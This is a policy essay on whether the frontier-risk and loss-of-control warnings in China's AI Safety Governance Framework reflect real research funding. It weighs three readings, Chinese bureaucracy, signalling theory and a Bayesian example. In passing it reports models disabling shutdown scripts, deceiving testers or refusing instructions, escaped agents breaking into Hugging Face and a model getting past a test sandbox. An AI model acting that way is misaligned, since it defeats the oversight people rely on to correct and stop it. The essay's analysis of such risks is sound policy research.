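# Does the Frontier-Risk Language in Chinese AI Frameworks Reflect a Real Research Priority?

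## The documents, the bodies behind them and the words they use

Every September since 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 has published a new edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of harms that AI could cause and measures against them. TC260 sets national cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first task" in its opening section, and a page later it warns that AI could escape human control.

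A government can believe both things, but work on each competes for the same researchers and computers. The effort behind development is easy to see. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy. Its targets include deploying applications across 90 percent of wide parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. It is harder to tell whether there is any comparable effort behind the warning, because the vocabulary is ambiguous and the officials who write the warnings mostly don't fund research.

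The Framework has had three editions. TC260 released the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), on 9 September 2024 to carry out President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to its introduction. Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, sorted the risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Xinhua announced Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This edition has an updated risk list and a new appendix on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

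### Frontier AI, frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was an American example and Moonshot's Kimi K3 a Chinese one. Frontier risk is the severe harm such models could cause if someone misuses them for a cyber, biological or chemical attack, or if people lose control of them. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes a clear case of misuse, in which an attacker with little skill types an instruction in ordinary language and gets a complex network intrusion.

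Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, a model might receive an order to shut down, disable the shutdown script and carry on with its task. TC260 cites industry reports of models doing this. Milder, unplanned incidents have already happened. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions escaped OpenAI agents that broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kimi K3 getting past a British government test sandbox (a sealed environment for trying out models) in August. Neither was a full loss of control, because people found out and could respond.

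These definitions exclude many real AI risks, such as biased hiring algorithms and leaks of personal data. Framework 3.0 covers both, as well as the danger that a foreign country cuts off China's supply of chips, all under a single Chinese word.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. On the cover of Framework 3.0, it becomes "Safety" in the document's English title and the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee printed underneath. When the first edition came out, China Daily (2024) reported it as a framework on AI "security". A pledge that Chinese companies signed in 2025 has one *anquan* in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English title (full text in IT之家, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, 2025). Jeffrey Ding translates the word as "Safety/Security" in *ChinAI #343*, part of his newsletter of translations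 from Chinese.

The ambiguity matters beyond translation because the meanings of *anquan* are far apart. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the word can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers associate with "AI safety", the cybersecurity of models, or content security, which means keeping AI output within state rules on politically sensitive and other prohibited information. A grant for "AI *anquan*" might therefore fund either a study of whether models deceive their testers or a better filter on what a chatbot can tell its users about Taiwan.

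"Controllable" has a similar problem. Senior Party leaders had long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan reads the phrase, from its context, as a demand for national control over the technology that has little to do with whether a model obeys its operator.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, examined an *anquan* standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to it. Colville infers that when these companies promise *anquan*, they mainly mean what the standard means by the term, and that Western readers who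 see a shared worry about rogue AI are engaging in wishful thinking.

This reading of the standard is hard to fault, but it does not apply to every use of the word. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*, and Sheehan inferred the meaning from the surrounding text. The phrase came after food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public safety and disaster response, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. So within a year the party-state used the same word for political content in one text and for something like an industrial disaster in another. Counting documents that mention AI *anquan* therefore reveals very little about priorities. The risks listed beside the word, and the test or money attached to it, are more useful evidence.

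### Who does what

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) gives the fullest public map of the Chinese AI bureaucracy. He warns that outsiders can barely see its turf wars and that parts of the map are informed speculation.

The Communist Party holds the real power and steers the ministries through commissions of senior leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the CAC serves as its office. Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Party's top committee, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose office has been in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) since 2023. The State Council issues the large development plans.

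The CAC has written and enforced most of China's binding AI rules. Its concern for most of that time was content security, but Sheehan sees it widening over the past two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents. Colville places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Sheehan places it under the cyberspace commission. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, which narrows the disagreement.

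TC260 does the CAC's technical drafting and has a new working group on AI *anquan* that Sheehan expects to become important for frontier risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC also uses the yearly Framework updates to keep its influence over AI policy. An agency with that motive might publish a long list of risks whether or not it was worried about any of them.

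Some of that responsibility has gone to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across government, though it never announced the assignment. The NDRC also leads the plan to spread AI through the economy and has much influence over funding. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical support for regulation, partly through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body.

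MOST matters here chiefly as a funder. It led China's early AI planning and now advises the top leadership on science, but Sheehan finds it less involved in domestic AI rules than it was before 2023. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is also a funder, awarding research grants mostly to scientists at universities and institutes.

The Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service, and its Chinese name also contains *anquan*. It takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported. That is a frontier risk by the definition above, but the danger he describes comes from a foreign power's models. Stronger network defence would address it without any research into whether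 models stay under control.

The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI abroad through its arms control department. Since July 2026 China has also had the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI at home.

Much of the technical knowledge is lower down, in companies and state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Asia Society's analysts conclude that no Chinese body has both expertise in evaluating frontier models and the authority to act on the results. They find a similar gap in Washington,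 so the gap alone is poor evidence of indifference. But because of it, no single agency's budget or staff list will show how much China cares about frontier risk.

### From an expert's report to a law

Chinese policy texts vary greatly in how binding they are. An expert report such as CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which is meant to guide action by industry, binds nobody. The Framework carries more weight, because a regulator guides it and many of the country's leading laboratories and companies help to write it, but it has no legal force either. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk management framework. TC260 also publishes practice guides, which its secretariat defines as technical documents that publicise standards and help people apply them (preface to *网络安全标准实践指南*, 2026, a draft guide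 to using AI).

A standard sets out a detailed procedure or test. Many Chinese standards are voluntary on paper but become binding in practice when a regulator relies on them. For example, a company must file a model with the CAC before launching it to the public, and Colville notes that the filing depends on meeting the CAC's standards. Regulations impose legal duties directly. The CAC usually issues them jointly with other ministries, as it did with the Interim Measures on generative AI services. Morrison Foerster's list of Chinese AI rules gives 15 August 2023 as the date those measures took effect.

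Laws rank highest. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, added in 2025, commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and *anquan* supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, it creates no detailed duties. The legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of a comprehensive law. Documents with more legal authority are therefore often less specific. The law covers risk prevention only in general terms, while a lower-ranking standard sets the number of test questions.

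Ideas from experts do reach higher-level policy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" in which scholars, journalists and companies feed ideas to officials, who narrow them into formal rules. For example, a MOST expert committee included human control over AI in a set of ethical norms in 2021, Xi's global initiative repeated it two years later, and TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 to implement that initiative. The move from framework to standard can be quick. Sheehan and Singer record that TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed for Framework 1.0 within four months, and that ten days after Framework 2.0 it was recruiting organisations to draft a standard on risk grading. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a later TC260 research report on agents proposed eight new standards, with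 six as priorities for the next year or two.

Party texts don't fit on this ladder because they have no legal force, yet ministries take direction from them. It can be unclear how high in the Party that direction comes from. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject, and adds that some may read the warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

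### How a priority becomes research money

Research funding follows a separate route. Leaders name a priority in a plan, and officials budget for it. MOST or the NSFC then issues a funding call, an invitation to apply for money for research on stated topics. Universities and laboratories submit proposals, reviewers rank them, and the winners hire people and eventually publish their results.

No step between report and law triggers this process. TC260 can include loss of control in three editions of a framework without MOST funding any work on it, and MOST could fund such work even if the Framework had never existed. Sheehan describes the CAC's powers as rules, registration and testing, and attributes influence over money to MOST and the NDRC. A funding call is therefore better evidence of a research priority than a clause in a framework, since someone has had to choose the topic over others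 and set money aside. It is still incomplete evidence, because companies pay for their own research and a state laboratory can spend its core funding on a subject that has never appeared in a call.

### Who watches from outside

Much of what English-language readers know about all this comes from a few organisations, and most of them have some stake in the answer.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing. The archive of its *AI Safety in China* shows that it publishes regular briefs and a yearly report on the state of the field, runs a platform that tests frontier models for risk, and hosts a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It also works on unofficial dialogues between experts and on engagement with the United Nations, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile of one of Concordia's managers. It co-wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI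 Laboratory, one of the institutions whose work it reports on. Much of its work would also lose its purpose if Chinese concern about frontier risk turned out not to be genuine.

The Carnegie Endowment's China researchers read the official texts closely and interview people in the system. One of them, Scott Singer, convenes unofficial US–China talks on AI. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis maps the bureaucracy and sends people to observe events first-hand, including the Shanghai conference covered in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The center openly argues for building up a US–China dialogue on AI safety, which makes more sense if Beijing means what it writes. These observers are also not fully independent of one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng and Carnegie's Singer as contributors,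 so agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it seems. The China Media Project leans towards scepticism, because people who study censorship for a living tend to notice it first.

None of this makes their reporting wrong, and some of what they report is contrary to their interests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

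## Three readings and what each one predicts

An official can believe that AI might escape human control and worry about it, yet spend the research budget on something else. The think tank in Concordia AI's brief took roughly that position. A warning in a policy document is therefore decent evidence that someone believes in the risk, weaker evidence that anyone worries about it, and poor evidence that it is a priority.

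### What would count as a research priority

SOAS China Institute's *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (2024) outlines a project that draws a similar distinction for nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. The project examines whether Chinese policy includes an awareness of existential risk and then, as the crucial step, whether that awareness has changed any policy. It excludes AI because its author doubts that AI is a comparable threat unless its misuse triggers a nuclear war.

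Chinese officials may believe that AI poses frontier risks without making research on those risks a priority. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert interviews, Matt Sheehan says that Americans fit every new result into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts in nearly every field. He says China's political leaders look at the same results without that conclusion in mind. Officials may also trust the state to deal with a rogue system when one appears. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond by switching the system off, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. An official who thinks that would work has little reason to fund research into why models resist shutdown.

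A bigger concern can also outweigh concern about frontier risks. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat a Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

Frontier risk is a real research priority for China if the state funds work on it by name, some researchers do that work as their main job, they publish results that others can check, and the work continues when it conflicts with other goals or has no diplomatic use. The funding must name frontier risk because money for AI *anquan* could go to content filters. The requirement that the work be a main job excludes eminent scientists who lend their names to a committee and return to their own laboratories. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A programme would meet it by continuing after foreign visitors have left, or by producing a test that delays a commercial launch.

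This definition will miss secret work, such as any research the Ministry of State Security might be doing on deceptive models. It also does not require spending on safety to match spending on development. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, and Xue Lan, who chairs the Ministry of Science and Technology's AI ethics committee, joined foreign colleagues in calling on large technology companies to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. China could fall far short of that share and still have a research priority under this definition.

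### Sincere concern

On this reading, officials fear frontier risk and want researchers to work on it. The best case for it starts with the scientists who advise them. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that the outcome would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Gao has also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Sheehan points out that academics like Gao staff China's government advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American peers.

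Sheehan found traces of the same worry in Party writing. After the Central Committee called for AI *anquan* oversight in July 2024, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published an op-ed urging research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. He concluded that evidence was mounting that China shared the concern about extreme risks, but he left open what it would do about them.

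The timing is the strongest part of this argument. Gao's paper came out two years before the first international AI safety summit. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was publishing on advanced AI as early as 2015, when there was hardly any diplomatic credit to gain from the subject.

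MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* treats official statements as signs that China wants to coordinate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI, so it has a strong interest in China being willing to make a deal. Its memo quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. Nearly everything in the memo is a speech, a signature or a declaration, and most of it had a foreign audience, so it would do little to persuade someone who already doubted the officials.

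### Diplomatic positioning

On the diplomatic positioning reading, the language serves foreign policy. Warnings about runaway AI make China look responsible, help it keep a role in writing international rules, and appeal to governments that distrust Washington. The officials involved may sincerely think the risk is real but have no plans to study it.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive. Its opening example is a UN meeting on 5 May 2026 where the Chinese speaker was a vice minister of science and technology, so the ministry that funds research also does some of the diplomacy.

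In DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets the founding of WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. But she also expects the talk of safety to lead to tighter rules and more testing before release.

The most specific claim concerns CnAISDA. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, judged that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which draws on that paper and shares its authors, calls CnAISDA more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

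In August 2024 Sheehan said that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes would be an especially strong signal to watch for. China launched CnAISDA six months later, but it fits diplomatic positioning at least as well as sincere concern, which is a reason for caution about such predictions. Sheehan was right, though, that the new body's mission, leadership and powers would be revealing.

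Diplomatic positioning is a weaker explanation for texts that have no obvious foreign audience. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not need to put AI next to food safety and industrial disasters in a plan for its own officials. Diplomatic positioning also cannot explain why Gao was worried in 2021, but it doesn't need to, because a foreign ministry can use a scientist's sincere fear.

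### Forward hedging

A government hedges if it considers loss of control unlikely for now but wants to be ready. Adding a paragraph to a framework takes almost no money or effort. It gives ministries a reason to monitor the field and start on standards, and it lets them move faster if the evidence becomes more worrying. Such a government could be sincere about the risk and still spend very little on research for years.

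Analysts rarely defend this reading by name, but some describe parts of it. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers considered the safety of foundation models (the large general models on which developers build applications) a distant, low-priority concern. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in 2026, when Xi Jinping featured AI risks and an early warning system prominently in his conference speech. A hedger would behave this way as the danger came closer. But Lu also thinks China's leaders have a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that they have the same worries, and leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

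Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics adds a reason to wait. He tells Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They believe American companies are handling the hard problems of security and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and that they can use that work. Chorzempa is talking about companies, but a ministry could reason the same way. Relying on American work fails if the Americans stop publishing their methods or if the first serious accident involves a Chinese model.

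Forward hedging is consistent with almost any level of spending, so to be testable it has to predict a change. If the government is hedging, it should raise its research spending within a budget cycle or two of the Hugging Face and sandbox incidents of summer 2026. If spending stays flat through several more such incidents, hedging will be hard to distinguish from indifference.

All three readings assume that a text is about frontier risk. The objection in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) still applies where *anquan* stands alone, but it is much weaker for the passages where TC260 describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

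### Scientists, regulators and diplomats

The people who produce this language have different jobs, so calling "China" sincere or hedging is a simplification. A scientist may put a warning into an expert report because of a technical result. A regulator may copy the warning into a framework in case it becomes relevant, and a diplomat may later quote the framework at the UN. The same sentence would then fit a different reading at each stage.

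Chinese reactions to a proposed slowdown illustrate the differences. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that technical and policy people outside the ministry were mostly sceptical of Amodei's motives and of whether a slowdown was feasible. But some influential members of the policy community told them in conversation that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response.

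Private remarks are harder to check than speeches, and a conversation with an American analyst also has a foreign audience. Still, the findings are a reason not to infer too much from the official anger. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always answer the attack. So even an official who was terrified of losing control of AI might have given the same reply.

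Some motives are domestic. Geopolitechs, for example, suggests that the CAC uses the yearly Framework to keep its influence. Singer and Sheehan's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment explains that the order in which agencies sign a major regulation partly reflects their standing, which affects their budgets and their officials' careers. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. An agency that can present AI as a danger within its field has a better claim to sign the next regulation early.

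Individuals can do this too. In 2024, Sheehan reported rumours that leading figures and institutions were lobbying for a Chinese AI safety institute. Such policy entrepreneurs, who promote a cause inside government and may gain from its success, might be sincere and also want a bigger laboratory. If the lobbying works, the state could fund serious frontier-risk research even though no senior leader is very worried about the risk. That research would count towards a priority as defined above, but it might end when its patron retires.

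### Control against speed

Channing Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the main Chinese tension over AI is between control and speed, so the search for a Chinese version of the American safety debate starts in the wrong place. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation focused on technological competition with China. In her account, Americans argue about safety versus speed, and focus on what a model might do and how much evidence developers should provide before releasing it. Chinese leaders, she writes, want the economy to adopt AI quickly but fear that its spread will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order.

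Her main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen lists six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He worries that hostile forces could use fake audio, video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

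Lee then places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on the side of speed, although she admits that the camps are not sharply divided. She finds a smaller community concerned with frontier risk around the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, and judges that it has far less institutional authority than either camp.

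Kevin Allison puts the point more bluntly in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis. He says Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. Emily Otto, in the same collection, replies in effect that this needn't matter. She expects that either country would try frantically to stop an AI that began to improve itself and went wrong. A ruling party that wants to control everything would obviously want to control its AI. But Otto's argument is only a reason to think Beijing would want to stop a disaster, not that it would pay for research beforehand.

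Chen's essay is weaker evidence than Lee suggests. A minister whose job includes political security will naturally put it first, and the head of a science agency might have ordered the list differently. Singer and Sheehan's history for the Carnegie Endowment gives the argument broader support. They find that since 2017 Chinese leaders have loosened controls on AI when they felt behind and tightened them when they felt strong. After ChatGPT exposed a gap in late 2022, the CAC first drafted a rule that in effect required truthful and accurate output from every model. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version of July 2023 was softer.

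The frontier-risk language doesn't follow this cycle very well. TC260 issued Framework 1.0 in September 2024, in the period that Singer and Sheehan call the Catch-Up Era, before the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence. Perhaps TC260 could issue the warning before that confidence returned because the warning had no legal force and so placed no burden on the industry.

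Lee's argument is mainly about how frontier risk ranks against other priorities. Some officials may be sincerely concerned, but the argument predicts that they will usually lose out on funding. It also changes what counts as evidence. In DigiChina's collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She suggests watching whether Xi's recent warnings lead to faster technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry, and on Lee's account tighter control is more likely.

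### Why some actions are better evidence than words

Words are weak evidence when someone who doesn't mean them can say them just as easily. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can be stronger evidence. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker, who finds it harder, 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

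A productive worker then spends 0.75 on schooling to earn 1 more, which is worth it. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, and so doesn't study. The diploma therefore identifies the productive workers, even though the schooling in Spence's model teaches them nothing. This works for any schooling requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the employer asks for less than 1, everybody studies, and if the employer asks for more than 2, nobody does, so in either case the employer can't tell which workers are productive.

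Both failures have counterparts in AI policy. A small grant for research on loss of control is like an easy diploma, since even an uninterested ministry could afford one for show. Agreeing to halt AI development is like an impossibly hard diploma. Even a worried government might refuse if it feared its rivals would carry on, so a Chinese refusal reveals little about how worried the Chinese government is. Actions between these extremes are more informative.

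The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to states in "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997) and distinguished two kinds of signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which takes money whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them only if they backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war.

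A research programme with its own computers is a sunk cost. A binding rule that a model must pass a loss-of-control test before release comes closer to tying regulators' hands, since they would have to block a Chinese model that failed or publicly waive the rule. The Framework is neither kind of commitment, because it cost little to write and carries no penalty for ignoring it.

The leaders in Fearon's model want foreigners to notice what they have spent. This complicates the question of Chinese priorities, because a government might fund a conspicuous research centre to impress visitors. Money that officials spend quietly, under a heading that only Chinese applicants are likely to read, is better evidence of what they want.

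Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, applies this reasoning to climate change. China has a selfish motive for clean energy, since it is the world's largest importer of oil and gas. But it has plenty of coal, so energy security alone cannot explain its huge effort to move away from coal or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. Chan infers that Chinese policymakers genuinely believe climate change is dangerous. The inference is good but not conclusive, because air pollution in Chinese cities is another reason to burn less coal.

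Similarly, media reports in 2026 suggested that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source AI models, which would be a real sacrifice because they are so popular abroad. In DigiChina's collection, Arcesati considers it unclear whether China would do this because it fears misaligned models or because it fears leaking technology. A sacrifice is evidence of one motive only if the alternative motives would not have led to it too.

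### What to look for

The table lists what each reading predicts for six kinds of evidence. These predictions are tendencies, so a single exception would not refute any of them.

| Evidence | Sincere concern | Diplomatic positioning | Forward hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Specific technical risks, also in instructions to domestic officials | Strongest wording in speeches and documents for foreign readers | Long lists of risks, with plans to monitor and grade them |
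| Diplomacy | Technical cooperation even when it is awkward or earns no credit | Most effort in forums that China leads or wants to lead | Open channels, but no promises that limit development |
| Money | Repeated funding calls that name loss of control or deceptive models | Conferences and secretariats, with little for laboratories | Small exploratory grants that grow after incidents |
| Staff | Permanent teams with their own computing power | Diplomats and famous scientists who have other jobs | A small core team and a list of experts to call |
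| Papers | Original work, including bad news about Chinese models | Position papers and joint statements, often in English | Tests and methods adapted from foreign research |
| Rules | Binding tests that can delay a release | Voluntary pledges that resemble foreign ones | Reserve powers and thresholds that officials can activate later |

Texts are the least useful evidence for telling the three readings apart. The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026, for example, was part of an argument for global governance that criticised unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Someone could cite it in support of any of the three readings. Funding and binding rules are more useful evidence, because diplomatic positioning gives officials little reason to provide either.

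Safety papers are mixed evidence of concern about frontier risk, because many techniques for making a model safe also make it a better product. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions, so a company or ministry might fund alignment research for purely commercial reasons. Studies of whether a model hides its abilities from testers are better evidence of concern because they have less commercial value.

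### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change the probability of each reading. You multiply each reading's starting probability by the chance of the observation if that reading were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. All the numbers below are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose each of the three readings starts with a probability of one third, and each gives a 0.9 chance that a new edition of the Framework will warn about loss of control. If the new edition does contain that warning, multiplying one third by 0.9 gives 0.3 for each reading, and rescaling returns each to one third. The warning doesn't change the probabilities because it was equally likely on every reading.

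Next, suppose that a ministry opens a dedicated funding line for research on loss of control. Say the chance of this was 0.7 under sincere concern, 0.1 under diplomatic positioning and 0.3 under forward hedging. Because the three readings started out equally likely, dividing each number by their sum, 1.1, gives the updated probabilities. Sincere concern rises to about 0.64, while diplomatic positioning falls to about 0.09 and forward hedging to about 0.27.

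Two reasonable people could agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions about China because they started with different probabilities. Someone more sceptical might start with 0.1 for sincere concern, 0.6 for diplomatic positioning and 0.3 for forward hedging. The same funding line would change these to about 0.32, 0.27 and 0.41, so hedging would replace diplomatic positioning as the most likely of the three explanations.

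Failing to find a funding line is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. If the three readings start out equally likely and the search was certain to find any line that existed, an empty result changes the probabilities to about 0.16 for sincere concern, 0.47 for diplomatic positioning and 0.37 for forward hedging. If the search would have found only half of such lines, the probabilities are about 0.27, 0.39 and 0.35, close to where they started. Chinese budgets are hard to search from abroad, so an empty result should usually change people's views less than it does.

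The rule also depends on each new observation adding information. When Xi uses a phrase in a speech, ministries and newspapers repeat it for months, and anyone who counts each repetition as separate evidence will become far too confident.

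## What the Chinese texts say and whom they address

Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 is an example of this repetition. In it, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months earlier. He had given the Politburo the same list of measures in April 2025, and the phrase about human control goes back to his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The passage therefore shows that TC260 follows Xi's speeches, which was not in dispute.

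The parts of the Framework that TC260 had to work out for itself are more informative: the description of how control might be lost, the place of that risk in the list, and the remedies. All three changed between 2024 and 2026.

### Loss of control in three editions

TC260 sorts AI risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, and application risks arise from its use. Framework 2.0 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society.

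| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A future AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans | Much the same, but after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee; models that already deceive testers or refuse instructions |
| Place in the text | Last of 26 risks, under ethics | A derivative risk, a governing principle and the first topic of a new appendix | Fourth item in the risk list, again a derivative risk, and a governing principle |
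| Countermeasures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; a long appendix on managing agents |
| Study or testing | Research on explainability and error correction; training of safety specialists | A system for assessing AI safety | Study of shared norms for catastrophic risks |

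TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. It gives no example and doesn't explain how an AI might escape human control. For the whole group of ethical risks, it recommends filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and equipping AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors with emergency controls. Only the emergency controls would help against an AI that was seeking power.

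The same edition is much more concrete about weapons. TC260 warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and tells developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and to trace how customers use their systems. So the committee could already give practical advice about one frontier risk in 2024, but it apparently had little to recommend on loss of control apart from scattered instructions to devise reliable alignment algorithms and to keep AI in key sectors under human authorisation.

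The Chinese and English versions of this item also differ slightly. The Straits Times translates the Chinese as saying that the scenario "could not be ruled out", while TC260's own English version reads "there is a risk". Diplomatic positioning would explain why the English is slightly more alarming, but the English is clumsy throughout, and a hurried translation would explain the difference just as well.

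In Framework 2.0, TC260 added the leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". According to Sheehan and Singer, the new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control and requires that people keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the edition.

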